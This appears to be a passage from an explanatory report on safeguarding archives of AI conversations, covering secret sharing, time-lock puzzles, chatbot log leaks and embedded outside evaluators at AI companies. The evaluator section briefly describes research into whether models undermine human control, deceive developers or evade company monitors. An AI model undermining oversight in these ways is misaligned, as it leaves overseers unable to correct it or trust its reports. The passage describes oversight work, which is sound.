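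Governments can take control of an archive they don't run. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer of Lavabit, a small email company. A court ordered Lavabit to hand over the encryption key that protected all its roughly 400,000 users. The owner eventually complied and closed the service.

Moving the archive to a treaty body would prevent one country from controlling it. But if the United States and China dominated that body, as they would under MIRI's draft, they might agree to use the archive against dissidents or smaller countries. A log of the world's prompts would help them do this far more than the fingerprints and short answers that Cankaya's system releases.

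### A key in five pieces

Dividing the key means that no holder can open the records alone. The usual method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. To share a secret among five parties so that any three can recover it, the system hides the secret in a curve. Suppose the secret is 42. The system picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the equation

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

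It gives the first holder f(1), which is 50, and the others 64, 84, 110 and 142. Then it deletes the equation. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value where x is zero, which is the secret. For the first three holders, the calculation is:

3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

Two holders learn nothing useful by comparing their numbers. The first two, for example, would find that the secret could be 42 if the third share is 84, 43 if it is 85, and so on for every other possibility. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely.

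The five shares might go to the AI company, a court, a privacy regulator, a university and a civil liberties group. If each holder had a 10% chance of being corrupted or hacked during some period, and these events were independent, the chance of at least three shares being compromised would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Two holders could also accidentally lose their shares without locking everyone out.

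The weakness of this design is that it assumes the holders act independently. Any three of the five can agree to open everything, and the other two may never find out. A government with power over three holders can order them to cooperate. If there is a 5% chance that it will, the risk of collusion is at least 5%, even if a calculation that assumes independence gives a much lower figure. Placing the shares in several countries makes coercion harder, but it also lets foreign holders block a murder investigation as easily as an abuse of power.

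In 1993 the US government proposed something similar for encrypted telephones. Each phone's Clipper chip would have a key that police could obtain with legal authority, and two agencies would each hold half of it. Both agencies, like the FBI, were part of the executive branch, so splitting the key gave little protection against a president who wanted to misuse it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to keep the encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Few people bought the phones, and the government dropped the plan.

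Threshold decryption can limit the damage from one mistake. If three holders assemble the key on a computer, that computer can copy the key and open every record. With threshold decryption, each holder instead applies its share of the key to one record and passes on only the result. The three results together open that record and no others. The people who read the record can still copy it, so the method doesn't protect the person whose conversation they opened.

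The holders also need time to decide whether a request is justified. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, requires at least three of seven designated people to be present when it uses its master signing key. This works well for a ceremony held about four times a year. Google received about 11,500 location warrants in 2020, or roughly 46 every working day. Key-holders facing that many requests for prompts would probably approve most of them without much thought, unless they had paid staff and the right to see the evidence.

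### Leaked conversations

Chatbot logs have leaked several times, usually because of ordinary mistakes:

- In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.
- In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret access keys.
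- In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Users had pressed a button to share them, and many probably expected only friends to see the link.
- In early 2026 a security researcher found about 300 million messages exposed by Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives people access to models from several companies.

More skilled thieves go after systems built for surveillance. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US phone companies. The hackers reportedly reached the equipment the companies use for court-approved wiretaps, which could reveal the Chinese spies the United States was watching. An archive of prompts would attract the same people. Text is also quick to steal. The 400 gigabytes that OpenAI's heaviest internal user goes through in a month would take about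 five minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second.

If customers store their own logs, one break-in no longer exposes everyone, but the number of breaches may rise. The logs would sit in thousands of smaller archives, and a dental practice is unlikely to guard its logs as well as a large cloud company does. Customers can also make the mistake that exposed the DeepSeek database, which nobody had protected with a password.

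### Locking records for years

Another option is to seal the records so that nobody can open them for a long time. The system could encrypt them and store parts of the key in different places, or lock the key behind a calculation that nobody can finish quickly. Some people favour sealing the records over deleting them because they think AI systems may have interests of their own, and that a future civilisation might want to preserve or restore the minds that took part in the recorded conversations.

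Ron Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner described such a time lock in 1996. The solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*. If *n* is 77 and the starting number is 2, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. A real puzzle uses an *n* with hundreds of digits and takes trillions of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers can't share the work. The puzzle's maker knows which two primes multiply to give *n* and can use them to compute the answer directly, so locking the record is quick.

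It is hard to predict how long the lock will last. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on one ordinary processor. Someone who stole sealed records could also wait for mathematicians, or AI systems, to find a weakness in the encryption. The puzzle's maker also has to destroy the two primes, because anyone who has them can open the record at any time.

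A long seal also removes most of the reasons for keeping records. In August 2026 Anthropic could trace a break-in from January because its staff could read the transcripts, and a record sealed until 2056 would not have helped. Sealing makes more sense for records of what heads of government ask AI systems to do. Leaders might behave better if they knew that historians would eventually read the records, and the delay would protect current military secrets. The public would still need proof that the sealed file was complete, because officials who could leave out a conversation would not have to worry about historians reading it.

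### Outside inspectors at the companies

Encryption can limit who opens a record, but somebody still has to check whether a company monitors its models properly and reports honestly what it finds. During 2026 the leading American companies began to let in inspectors who neither own the companies nor work for the government.

In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader, "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk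 assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides which information belongs in them.

Three weeks later, METR used this power in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back details that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

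*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the company's August risk report, was done under previous terms that gave METR weaker rights. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but removed nothing from it. The review relied only on the company's internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Inspectors who see more will usually have more to leave out, so a lack of redactions may just mean that they saw little.

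OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. Each has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the longest assignment whose length is public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can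 publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and tests, and some of OpenAI's private evaluations. They will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but aren't allowed to publish results about such models. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The full version of its findings, including material the public can't see, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's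 board, which is above the company's management.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will examine the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much more like contract work than outside inspection.

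Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, and many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention problems that official documents omit. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

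Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra writes that other companies can then copy good methods, and scientists with no stake in the industry can reach their own conclusions. Outsiders can also judge whether the inspectors are competent and tough enough, which partly solves the problem of who watches the overseer. Cotra accepts that companies' trade secrets will prevent complete openness, and the redactions at Anthropic six weeks later showed how large that exception can be.

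Publishing evidence works well for a company's own tests, but it can't work the same way for customers' prompts. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will not establish whether its staff open customers' conversations only for good reasons. An assessor could check this without reading much, by picking 300 entries at random from the access log. If every one had a good reason, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all openings were unjustified, and could publish that figure without publishing any conversation. This depends on the log being complete, which a company could show with commitments made at the time of each access.

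Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR and the other evaluators are at these companies by agreement, and the companies control much of what the public learns. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies but might make them more dependent on the government.

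### Who might hold the keys

A scheme could combine several of these holders. For example, a company could scan traffic while a court and a regulator control access to the stored text. The table assumes each holder has only the access the designs above would give it.

| Key-holder | What it could see | What it could abuse | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | All the text on its service, including the model's reasoning | Rivals' trade secrets and critics' conversations | Regulators, courts and embedded assessors, if the access log is complete |
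| Business customer | Its own staff's prompts and the answers, but seldom the full reasoning | Records of its employees, or evidence against itself that it could delete | Its regulators and auditors, and the AI company if it receives alerts |
| National government | Any readable archive that its laws can reach | Conversations of opponents, journalists and minorities | Courts, legislators and the press, where they are independent |
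| Treaty body | Fingerprints and short results, or full text if states agreed to a central archive | Accusations against a rival, or secrets passed to a member state | Member states with their own copies of the evidence |
| Embedded assessor | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company's secrets, or its own reputation, by approving poor safeguards | Readers of its evidence, as far as redactions allow |
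| Five parties, with three needed | Only the records that three of them agree to open | Every record, if three collude, or a veto over urgent investigations | The other two, if every opening appears in a log they can read |
| Nobody, until a time lock opens | Nothing at first, then the whole record | Everything in it, for anyone who solves the puzzle early | Hardly anyone, since a thief can work on a copy in private |
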